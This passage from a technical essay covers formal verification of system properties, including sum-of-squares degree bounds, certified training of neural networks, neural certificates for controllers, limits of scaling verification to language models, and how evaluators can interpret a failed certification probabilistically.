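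Here L measures how slowly the constraint violation grows as a point moves away from K. For the interval from −1 to 1, a point a small distance t outside violates the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 by about 2t, so L = 1. The same point violates the constraint (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0 by only about 8t³, so L = 3 if that constraint is used instead.

In October 2026 two groups found the true worst-case growth, which is log²(1/ε)/√ε and does not depend on L. The table shows each bound for ten variables, L = 1 and ε = 0.01. It leaves out constant factors, so the last column shows only how fast the bounds improved.

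| Year | Growth of the degree | Ten variables, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | exponential in a power of 1/ε | |
| 2021 | (1/ε)^(2.5nL), for n variables | 10⁵⁰ |
| 2025 | (1/ε)^(7L + 3) | 10²⁰ |
| May 2026 | (1/ε)^(2L) | 10,000 |
| October 2026 | log²(1/ε)/√ε | about 200 |

One of the October papers, *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin* (Zhao and Gan, 2026), gives a conventional proof. For the other, *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*, Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (2026) worked with extensive help from AI and published proofs that the proof checker Lean has verified. They left out the AI's written proofs because these would not help people understand the mathematics, and they are preparing their own explanations.

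An example in one variable shows the effect of the margin exactly. Describe the interval from −1 to 1 by (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0, and let f = 1 − x². We saw earlier that f has no certificate with this description. Adding 1/3 is enough to give it one:

1 − x² + 1/3 = (2x³ − 3x)²/3 + (4/3)(1 − x²)³.

This certificate has degree six, so it belongs to level 3 of the Lasserre hierarchy. Henrion (2025), in *Solving Stengle's Example in Rational Arithmetic*, proved that for r ≥ 3, level r can certify f + ε exactly when ε is at least 1/(r(r − 2)). The required levels are therefore:

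| Margin ε | Level needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 102 |
| 0.000001 | 1,002 |

Each time the margin shrinks by a factor of 100, the level grows by a factor of about 10. A certificate has the form f + ε = σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²)³, where σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares. When ε = 0.0001, the left side is −0.0001 at x² = 1.0002, just outside the interval, while (1 − x²)³ is only −8 × 10⁻¹². Since σ₀ is not negative, σ₁ must be at least 12.5 million there. But at x = 0.9, σ₁ must be below 28 by the same identity. A polynomial can rise this steeply over such a short distance only if its degree is high.

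With one variable, level 102 is still easy, because the largest Gram matrix has only 103 rows. With five variables, the matrix would have 6,188 rows at level 12 and about 106 million at level 102.

The difficulty in this example comes from how the interval is described, and it disappears if the constraint is written as 1 − x² ≥ 0. In *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, Henrion and Safey El Din (2026) proved that with one variable, the level grows no faster than 1/√ε for any description of a bounded set. The worst case of Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues has three variables and also uses an awkward description. The claim is that z ≥ 0 on the part of the unit ball where x, y and z are all nonnegative, but the condition on z is written as xyz + z⁵ ≥ 0.

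A better description of the set can lower the level a proof needs. Suppose that at every boundary point, the gradients of the constraints that equal zero there are linearly independent, as they are for balls and cubes with their usual descriptions. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues prove that the required level then grows at most like ε^(−1/4) as the margin ε shrinks, so a margin 10,000 times smaller raises this bound by a factor of only 10. For the three-variable form of Motzkin's polynomial on a cube, the level grows more slowly, like ε^(−1/6), but no level is enough when the margin is zero.

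These bounds all treat the number of variables as fixed, and the constants they omit can grow quickly with that number. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, for example, the bound we want to prove stays well above the true maximum, but the degree needed to prove it still grows with the matrix size. A wide margin therefore guarantees that a certificate exists on a bounded set, but finding it may take too much computation.

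### Rounding and rational certificates

Deciding whether a polynomial is a sum of squares means solving a semidefinite program. The usual estimates of how long this takes count each arithmetic operation as one step, however large the numbers are, and the numbers can become enormous. For example, a semidefinite program can require x₁ = 2 and xᵢ₊₁ ≥ xᵢ² for each later variable, because the inequality holds exactly when the matrix with rows (1, xᵢ) and (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) is positive semidefinite. The fortieth variable then has at least about 550 billion binary digits. Nobody knows whether a computer can solve every semidefinite program in polynomial time when operations on longer numbers count as more steps.

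For sums of squares, Gärtner, Magron and Vallentin (2026), in *Sums of Squares in Polynomial Time*, proved that a computer can do so up to a tolerance. Given a polynomial p and a tolerance ε, their algorithm reports one of two things:

- some sum of squares is within ε of p;
- some polynomial that is not a sum of squares is within ε of p.

Distance here means the ordinary distance between lists of coefficients. Near the edge of the set of sums of squares, both reports are true and the algorithm may give either. But the table of values L in the first section, which proved that M is not a sum of squares, also implies that M is at least 0.0047 away from every sum of squares. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm must therefore give the second report for M.

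The first report is not a proof that p is nonnegative, since p may lie just outside the set. For a proof, we need a Gram matrix that reproduces p exactly. If p has a Gram matrix whose eigenvalues are all at least ε, a computer can find one with rational entries in polynomial time. It computes an approximate matrix, rounds it and corrects the small errors in the coefficients. These changes are too small to make any eigenvalue negative.

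On the edge of the set there is no such room, and a rational certificate may not exist. Claus Scheiderer proved this in 2016 with examples such as

x⁴ + xy³ + y⁴ − 3x²yz − 4xy²z + 2x²z² + xz³ + yz³ + z⁴.

This polynomial is the product of the four factors x + αy + α²z, where α runs over the roots of t⁴ − t + 1 = 0. None of the roots is real, so the factors form two pairs of complex conjugates. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives A + iB for some real polynomials A and B, and the other two factors give A − iB. The product is therefore A² + B², a sum of squares. But A and B have irrational coefficients, and Scheiderer proved that the polynomial is not a sum of squares of polynomials with rational coefficients.

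The example is a form of degree four in three variables, one of the cases in which Hilbert proved that every nonnegative form is a sum of squares. Even in this case, a program that stores only rational numbers will fail to certify some true claims. It could store A and B exactly if it recorded α as a root of t⁴ − t + 1, which again means allowing a larger class of certificates.

### Training a network to find certificates

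Machine learning can reduce the computation needed to search for certificates. The full list of monomials behind a Gram matrix is often much longer than necessary. For polynomials of degree 20 in eight variables, it has 43,758 monomials, though a particular polynomial may need only 30. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict a short list.

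They made more than 100 million training examples by working backwards. They chose a short list of monomials and a random positive semidefinite matrix, then multiplied out to get a polynomial that was certain to be a sum of squares. For a new polynomial, the method has three steps:

1. The transformer proposes a list, and a simple procedure adds monomials until every term of the polynomial is a product of two monomials on the list.
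2. A solver looks for a Gram matrix on this list.
3. If it finds none, the program adds more monomials, starting with those the transformer proposes most often when the variables are reordered, and tries again.

The last list it tries contains every monomial that could appear in a sum of squares, and a standard method uses this list from the start. A bad prediction can therefore waste time but cannot change the answer. The table compares average times for polynomials built from dense matrices.

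| Variables | Degree | With the transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 s | 0.28 s |
| 6 | 12 | 1.01 s | 2.44 s |
| 8 | 20 | 3.4 s | 309.4 s |
| 6 | 20 | 18.3 s | 1,629.6 s |

The new method was slower on the smallest problems and about 90 times faster on the largest in the table. In a separate test with 100 variables and degree 10, three existing programs ran out of time or memory, while the new method took 18.3 seconds on average. However, the researchers constructed all these test polynomials to have a short list. They note that no widely available collection of real problems exists.

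For M, the standard list contains only 1, xy, x²y and xy², and the program correctly reports that M is not a sum of squares. Better predictions could not change this result, and they would not save time, because the program has to try the last list before it can report a failure. A learned search could still help with M by looking for a different kind of certificate, such as a multiplier or a division into cases.

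### Problems in which truth outruns proof

Tarski's theorem depends on the variables being real numbers. For some closely related inequalities, any given proof system will fail to prove some true claims.

One example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined. Let d be the probability that two randomly chosen points are joined, and t the probability that three randomly chosen points are all joined to each other. Every graph satisfies

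t ≥ d(2d − 1).

Equality holds only when d has the form 1 − 1/k for a positive integer k, such as 0, 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4. For instance, if we divide the points into three equal groups and join every pair from different groups, then d = 2/3 and t = 2/9, so the two sides are equal.

These densities can therefore single out the whole numbers k, which polynomial inequalities over the reals cannot do. Hamed Hatami and Serguei Norine used this in 2011 to translate questions about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations into inequalities between graph densities. Yuri Matiyasevich had shown in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have whole-number solutions, so no algorithm can decide which linear inequalities between graph densities hold for every graph.

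The undecidability of inequalities between graph densities also limits proofs. If an inequality is false, some finite graph violates it, and a computer that checks all graphs one by one will eventually find that graph. Suppose every true inequality had a proof in some fixed, sound system whose proofs a computer can check. A second computer could then go through all possible proofs, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would decide every inequality, which is impossible. So every such system leaves some true inequality unproved, no matter how long the proofs may be.

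A second example replaces the real variables with matrices, for which XY and YX can differ. A polynomial in such variables is positive if it always produces a positive semidefinite matrix. William Helton proved in 2002 that every positive polynomial of this kind is a sum of squares, so there is no gap here. This is consistent with M, because if we replace x and y in M with matrices, in any order that keeps the result symmetric, some choice of matrices gives a negative eigenvalue. Otherwise the matrix version would be a sum of squares by Helton's theorem, and substituting numbers for the matrices would make M a sum of squares too, which it is not.

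The situation changes if there are two families of variables and each variable in one commutes with every variable in the other. Physicists use such families to describe measurements by two separated observers. Polynomials in these variables form a tensor product of free algebras. Arthur Mehta, William Slofstra and Yuming Zhao proved in 2023 that no algorithm can decide which of these polynomials are positive, and that no proof system can certify all the positive ones.

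### Networks that run in a loop

A neural network can also leave the reach of Tarski's theorem if it runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a ReLU network with at most four units per layer that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. The safety question is whether any starting point in a given box ever reaches a forbidden box. The answer becomes harder to find as we relax the limit T on the number of steps:

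| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does one given starting point reach the forbidden box within T steps, with T written in tally marks? | Polynomial time |
| Does any starting point in a box reach it within T steps, with T written in tally marks? | NP-complete |
| The same, with T written in digits | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable |

How T is written matters because complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the input. A billion takes ten digits or a billion tally marks, so writing T in digits makes the input far shorter without reducing the number of steps.

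NEXP, the version of NP that allows exponential time, is provably larger than NP. So when the limit on the number of steps is written in digits, every sound, quickly checkable format leaves some true safety claims without a certificate of polynomial length. For a single pass through a network, that conclusion required assuming that NP and coNP differ. With no limit on the number of steps, the argument about graph densities applies again, and every sound proof system leaves some true safety claim without a proof.

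In the proof, the network imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape of zeros and ones. The network stores the tape as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. To read the first symbol, the network only has to distinguish numbers up to 1/2 from numbers of at least 3/4, which a continuous function can do because there is a gap between them. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the first digit, which turns 31/64 into 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4. Most starting points in a box do not represent a tape, so the network uses its fourth number to mark any run that reads an invalid digit.

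This requires exact arithmetic. Each multiplication by 4 multiplies any rounding error by 4, and an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 12 base-4 digits. If each of the four numbers has 32 bits, the network has at most 2¹²⁸ possible states, so it must repeat a state within 2¹²⁸ steps and then cycle through states it has already visited. The safety question is therefore decidable even with no limit on the number of steps, although checking every state would take far too long.

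### Rice's theorem and a single model run

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason nobody can verify AI systems. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, an algorithm that could decide whether any program ever outputs a forbidden message could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p silently and then outputs the message. The new program outputs the message exactly when p halts, so deciding whether the new program is safe would also decide whether p halts.

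This argument applies only to programs that can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. A single run of a language model is limited in both. The model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, its context holds a limited number of them, and it computes with numbers of finite precision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. If we treat random choices as part of the input, checking every case would settle any precisely stated claim about a single run, as it would for any finite machine, but no computer could ever finish.

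An agent is closer to the programs in Rice's theorem, because it calls a model repeatedly and can store notes in files. With unlimited storage, questions about what it will ever do can become undecidable. Real storage is finite, but it has so many possible states that this helps little in practice. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and does not prevent a developer from building a particular agent together with a proof that it is safe.

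## Whether systems can be trained so that their properties are certifiable

A developer can choose to deploy a network whose safety claims are easy to prove. Hilbert's theorem concerns polynomials that are already given, so someone who needs to know whether Motzkin's polynomial M is nonnegative has to work with M itself.

The same freedom would remove the difficulty for polynomials. Suppose an engineer needs only a nonnegative polynomial close to M on a bounded region. Since M is never negative, √M is continuous, and by a theorem of Weierstrass some polynomial q approximates it as closely as needed on that region. Then q² is close to M and is a sum of squares by construction, but it may need a much higher degree than M.

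A similar result holds for neural networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that networks certified by interval propagation can approximate any continuous function to any precision. The convex barriers therefore apply to particular networks, and a different network that computes nearly the same function may avoid them. Training may not find such a network in practice, and results so far fall well short of the theoretical limit.

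### Training on attacks, on bounds, or on both

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network scores wrong answers above the right one. To make the network robust, a developer wants to reduce the worst loss over all allowed perturbations of each training image. Computing that worst loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods use an estimate that is either too low or too high.

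Adversarial training may underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack it uses can miss the most harmful perturbation. The attack changes the image's pixels step by step to raise the loss, and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the altered image.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin over each wrong class. The network trains on the loss that these bounds would produce, which may be higher than the true worst-case loss. If all the bounds for an image are positive, the training step also proves that the network is robust on that image.

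The most successful recent methods combine the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the mixed loss

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. A close relative, CC-IBP, mixes the margins instead and then computes the loss of the mixture.

A common two-class loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose an attack lowers the margin to 2, while interval propagation proves only that it is at least −3. The loss is 0.127 at the attacked margin and 3.049 at the bound. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.156, and CC-IBP, whose mixed margin is 1.95, gives 0.133. Even at a weight of 1%, the loss at the bound makes up about a fifth of the MTL-IBP loss, because the bound is so loose.

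### A teacher and a student

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, Alessandro De Palma compares networks that have the same seven-layer, mostly convolutional design but were trained differently. The "teacher" was trained adversarially with a ten-step attack. The "student" was trained on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that rewarded reproducing the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer.

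De Palma used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to measure empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of test images still classified correctly after the attacks. To measure certified accuracy, De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier for up to 600 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 has 1,000. A perturbation of 2/255 changes each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

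| Images and perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
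| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier could prove almost none of the claims about the teacher but nearly two thirds of those about the student. The student's standard accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images, was 6.7 percentage points lower than the teacher's. The loss was 23 points at 8/255 and 12 points on ImageNet64, where it equaled 30% of the images that the teacher got right. The total loss in accuracy from making a network certifiable may be larger, because adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy too.

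The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. The other columns cover the full test sets, so the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy can exceed its accuracy after attack, which would be impossible on the same images. The ImageNet64 student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full test set. Chance would rarely shift the figure by more than about 3 points in a random sample of 500, so the first 500 are not representative. The comparison of teacher and student is still fair because both were certified on the same images.

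Like most earlier researchers in this field, De Palma tuned the training settings on the same images used for the final evaluation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that tuning on separate images instead always gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

### Between the attack and the certificate

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy can't exceed it, and accuracy after an attack can't fall below it. On the full test sets, the students' true robust accuracy therefore lies in these ranges:

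| Images and perturbation | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.60% | 70.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.52% | 36.80% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.88% | 32.30% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 13.96% | 17.87% |

For the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, the true robust accuracy lies between about 1% and 73%, so these figures don't show whether the teacher or the student is more robust. If the teacher's true figure is 73%, the student is less robust, but more of its robustness can be proved. If it is 50%, the student is more robust, and AutoAttack failed to find attacks that exist on almost a quarter of the images.

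The student's results give some reason to believe the higher figure. Against the student, AutoAttack missed successful perturbations on at most 6% of images. If it is equally reliable against the teacher, most of the claims in the teacher's 72-point range are true but unproven. But the teacher was trained specifically to resist attacks, which may have left weaknesses that attacks are bad at finding. AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining several different attacks.

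The lower end of the range depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* describes a network for handwritten digits trained on bounds from one semidefinite relaxation. A verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the inputs, and one based on a different semidefinite relaxation certified 22%. Used one after the other, they certified 36%, because each certified inputs that the other missed. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs were robust. Training for certifiability thus means training for a particular class of certificates, and an evaluator who uses a different verifier may see less of the benefit.

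For networks trained this way, verifiers tend to find a proof quickly or not at all. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. This didn't change the set of best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, but it reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

None of this work proved any properties of the teacher. Certified training replaces one network with another, and different claims are true of the new one. It can therefore help a developer who has not yet trained a system, but it can't help an evaluator judge a finished one.

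### Why looser bounds have trained better networks

For years, tighter relaxations worked less well for training than interval propagation, even though interval propagation gives some of the loosest bounds available. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations. They measured the tightness of each relaxation by how much it could certify on one ordinary network.

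| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect training algorithm would not behave like this. The bounds from hBox are always at least as tight as those from interval propagation, so hBox can certify any network that intervals can. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best one for intervals, but training failed to find it.

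Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure partly to sudden jumps in the bounds. For a ReLU unit y = max(x, 0) with x between l and u, CROWN uses one of two lower bounds: y ≥ 0 if u is at most −l, and y ≥ x otherwise. Suppose x lies between −1 and u and the network outputs y − x, whose true minimum is 0. While u is at most 1, CROWN uses y ≥ 0 and obtains the bound −u. Once u exceeds 1, it uses y ≥ x and obtains the exact answer, 0. Training follows the local slope of the bound, so when u is below 1 it reduces u, moving away from the values that give the exact answer.

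DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way that also makes training harder. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations and found that improving one property often worsened another. A later method averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the CROWN example, this would turn the jump at u = 1 into a slope that training can follow. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that with this averaging, tight relaxations beat the best earlier methods in many settings with the same network design. The paradox therefore seems to be an optimization problem rather than a general reason to prefer loose bounds.

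Interval training loses accuracy partly because it penalizes cancellation between terms that depend on the same quantity, even where that cancellation would help the network classify images. The penalty arises because interval propagation gives loose bounds wherever such terms cancel, and the network is trained on those bounds. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), this strongly restricts what the network learns. Making the network wider improves the results, but making it deeper does not.

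Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more at a perturbation radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. In De Palma's comparison of published results, the best interval-trained network at 2/255 has a standard accuracy of 68.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.18%, compared with 81.55% and 64.60% for the new student. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 48.94% to 55.13%, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.52%. SortNet, a network with a specialized design, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39% at that radius.

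### Networks with a certificate built in

SortNet belongs to a family of networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than that distance. If distance is Euclidean, the difference between two class scores changes by at most √2·ε when the input moves by ε. So if the top score at an input exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, the prediction there is certified against changes of up to ε, and checking this takes only one run of the network. Designing a network this way is the closest counterpart to choosing q² in place of M.

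Such networks are difficult to make accurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. A perturbation of that size is still tiny. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 colour values, and if these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

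### Controllers trained together with a proof

A certificate for an image classifier covers only inputs close to one image, so each new image needs its own certificate. In control engineering, a single certificate can cover every state a system may start from.

Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, considers a robot that should reach a target without entering an unsafe region, while random noise disturbs its motion. The certificate is a function V of the robot's state that is never negative and meets three conditions:

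- V is at most p wherever the robot may start;
- V is at least q throughout the unsafe region, where q is larger than p;
- outside the target and the unsafe region, V falls on average at no less than some fixed positive rate.

The probability of reaching the target first is then at least 1 − p/q. V never rises on average, so the chance that it grows from p to q is at most p/q. Since V can't be negative, it also can't keep falling forever, so the robot must eventually reach either the target or a state where V is at least q.

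For example, let a point in the plane drift towards the origin under weak noise, and let V be its squared distance from the origin. Suppose V changes on average at the rate −2V + 0.02. Take the target to be the disc where V ≤ 0.02. Outside it, V falls on average at a rate of at least 0.02. If the point starts within distance 1 of the origin and the unsafe region begins at distance 5, then p = 1 and q = 25, and the point reaches the target safely with probability at least 96%.

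For complicated systems nobody can guess V, so researchers train a neural network to play its role. Each condition becomes part of the loss. At a sampled unsafe state x, for instance, the loss includes max(q − V(x), 0), which is zero when the condition holds. A loss of zero on the samples proves nothing about the states between them, and this is where a second program comes in. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the loop:

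1. A learner trains V on a finite set of states.
2. A separate solver, which reasons about formulas over the real numbers, searches the whole state space for a violation.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to its set and trains again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, V is a valid certificate.

The learner can train the controller along with the certificate. If it finds no certificate for one controller, the loop can move to another whose behavior is easier to prove. A team at the University of Waterloo has also used this approach, and the university's *Who watches the AI watchman?* reports that it matched or exceeded traditional methods on several difficult control problems.

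The systems are small. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, one benchmark of such certificates had networks with two to six inputs and about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Another benchmark, for a small drone, had networks with six inputs and 275 parameters. To make verification easier, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

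Abate says there is an acute need for methods that scale. One approach drops the solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. It can handle larger systems, but it gives a probably approximately correct guarantee instead of a proof about every state.

### Language models

Work on language models is at a much earlier stage. The 2026 competition included a benchmark designed to encourage verification of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its two image classifiers have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The designers also replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with a different one. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 10,000 times as large as either classifier.

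The competition's language benchmark is smaller still. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Verification covers only the classifier. Other researchers are working on the transformer itself. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) deals with attention, the step that combines information from different words, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with bounds on probabilities.

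LipNeXt shows that size alone does not prevent a billion-parameter model from being certified. But its layers do not use attention, and ordinary attention has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change in its inputs. To certify an attention-based model this way, a developer would have to redesign it as well as retrain it.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma trained the student networks with an eight-step attack on every image. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the interval bounds take about as much as two, because they require passing a lower and an upper value through the network. Including the training step itself, the total is roughly 11 times the usual computation. With the one-step attack De Palma used on the other benchmarks, it is about four times. A training run that would normally cost $100 million would cost between $400 million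 and $1.1 billion.

Lost capability could matter more to a developer than the cost of computing. If a language model lost anything like 30% of its correct answers, as the ImageNet64 student did, few people would choose it over an uncertified competitor. Results from image classifiers can't tell us how large the loss would be, but language models are much deeper, and interval training has worked poorly on deep networks.

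Verification would add computation for every prompt. De Palma estimates that verifying the student on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 would take about 110,000 seconds, or 11 seconds per image, and notes that this rules out verifying each input in real time. Small changes to an image form a box that a verifier can bound, but text has no equally natural counterpart. If each word in a 100-word prompt has five acceptable substitutes, there are 6¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁷⁸. Interval bounds can cover them all at once by enclosing each word's possible representations in a box, but the box also contains points that correspond to no word, and the developer would spend training effort making the model behave well on those points too.

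## What a failed certification should tell an evaluator

Few developers train their systems to be certifiable, so an evaluator who tries to prove a safety claim about one will often fail. How much a failure should worry the evaluator depends mainly on how often the method succeeds on claims that are true.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

After an attempt to verify it, a claim is "proved" if the method returned a valid certificate, "refuted" if someone found a case that violates the claim, and "undecided" if neither happened.

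When certification fails, the result is "undecided", which is neither a pass nor a fail. For example, a sum-of-squares solver can certify neither Motzkin's polynomial M nor M − 1/10 as nonnegative, although M is nonnegative and M − 1/10 is not. The solver's failure at least shows that no sum-of-squares certificate exists, whereas a verifier that runs out of time might have found a certificate with another hour.

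The usual statistics for image classifiers don't report the third verdict, undecided, separately. Certified accuracy groups undecided images with refuted ones, and accuracy after an attack groups them with proved ones. For the adversarially trained teacher network in the previous section, the undecided share was about 72 percentage points, so the network looks nearly worthless by certified accuracy and fairly robust by accuracy after an attack.

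### How much a failure lowers the probability

Suppose an evaluator initially gives a claim probability p of being true, and then tries a sound method that certifies a share c of the true claims of this kind. The attempt can fail in two ways. Either the claim is true and the method misses it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the claim is false, which has probability 1 − p. Because the method is sound, every false claim ends in failure. The probability that the claim is true after a failed attempt is therefore

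p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

Put in terms of odds, a failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − c.

With p = 0.9, for example, 1,000 such claims would include 900 true ones and 100 false ones. If c is 0.016, the method certifies about 14 of the true claims and fails on the other 886 and all 100 false ones. The probability that a claim is true after a failure is then 886/986, or about 0.90, so the failure is almost no evidence against the claim. If c is 0.91, the method certifies 819 true claims and fails on the other 81 and all 100 false ones. The probability is then 81/181, or about 0.45, so the claim is more likely false than true.

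Both values of c come from networks in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The first is for the teacher, which De Palma trained without aiming for certification, and the second is for the student, trained to be certifiable. Each value is the share of images that the verifier certified divided by the share that survived the attacks. These are rough estimates, each from one network, and the certified shares cover only the first 500 test images.

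These values of c are also lower bounds. Some images that survived the attacks may not be truly robust, in which case the verifier certified a larger share of the truly robust ones. A larger c lowers the probability of robustness after a failed certification, so 0.90 and 0.45 are upper bounds for this prior. For the teacher, the difference is probably small. Even if only 20% of its answers were truly robust, instead of the 73% that survived, c would be 0.06 and the probability after a failure would still be 0.89.

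The prior matters as much as the method:

| Prior p | After failure, c = 0.016 | After failure, c = 0.5 | After failure, c = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who has run the method on many similar claims can check the prior against the results. If the method certified a share s of the claims, then s = pc, and the formula becomes (p − s)/(1 − s). The prior for such claims can't be lower than s, since every certified claim is true. About 91% of the student's answers that survived the attacks had certificates, so a prior of 0.9 would be too low for them. With a prior of 0.92, the probability that an answer is true after certification fails is 0.11, and with a prior of 0.99 it is 0.89. When a method certifies nearly everything, the few remaining claims need individual attention, because a small error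 in the prior can greatly change the probability that they are true.

### When the gap is a weak excuse

A developer who has no proof can always point out that some true claims have no certificate. This is correct, but it applies equally to every unproved claim, including the false ones. It excuses the missing proof only when c is low for that kind of claim, so an evaluator should ask the developer to estimate c.

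An evaluator can estimate c by running the method on claims already known to be true. Troxell and colleagues did this with their robust-by-construction networks, and on one family the best verifier gave the right answer in 36 of 46 cases, so c was about 0.78. With a prior of 0.9 that the claim is true, a failure on a similar network would lower the probability to 0.66. A developer who blamed that failure on the certification gap would be asking the evaluator to ignore substantial evidence.

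Developers also influence c, through both their choice of verifier and how they train the system. A weak verifier fails on almost everything, so its failure is little evidence that a claim is false. An evaluator can respond by running a stronger verifier, but further failures count for less if the methods share a weakness. If two verifiers certify the same half of all true claims, the second's failure adds no evidence to the first's. If the developer could have trained a certifiable version of the system and chose not to, the missing proof is partly a result of that choice.

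Even a good explanation for a failed certification is no evidence that the claim is true. A failure never raises the claim's probability above the prior, p. When c is close to zero, the probability stays close to p, and the developer still has to justify that prior by other means. If a regulator requires 99% confidence before deployment, a claim that started at 90% and stayed there does not meet the requirement.

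Evaluators can make the opposite mistake of treating every missing proof as a failed test. For a system like the teacher, they could then reject more than 98% of the true claims.

### What to do about an undecided claim

Searching for counterexamples is usually the cheapest next step. If the search would find one for a share r of false claims, then the probability that an undecided claim is true becomes

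p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

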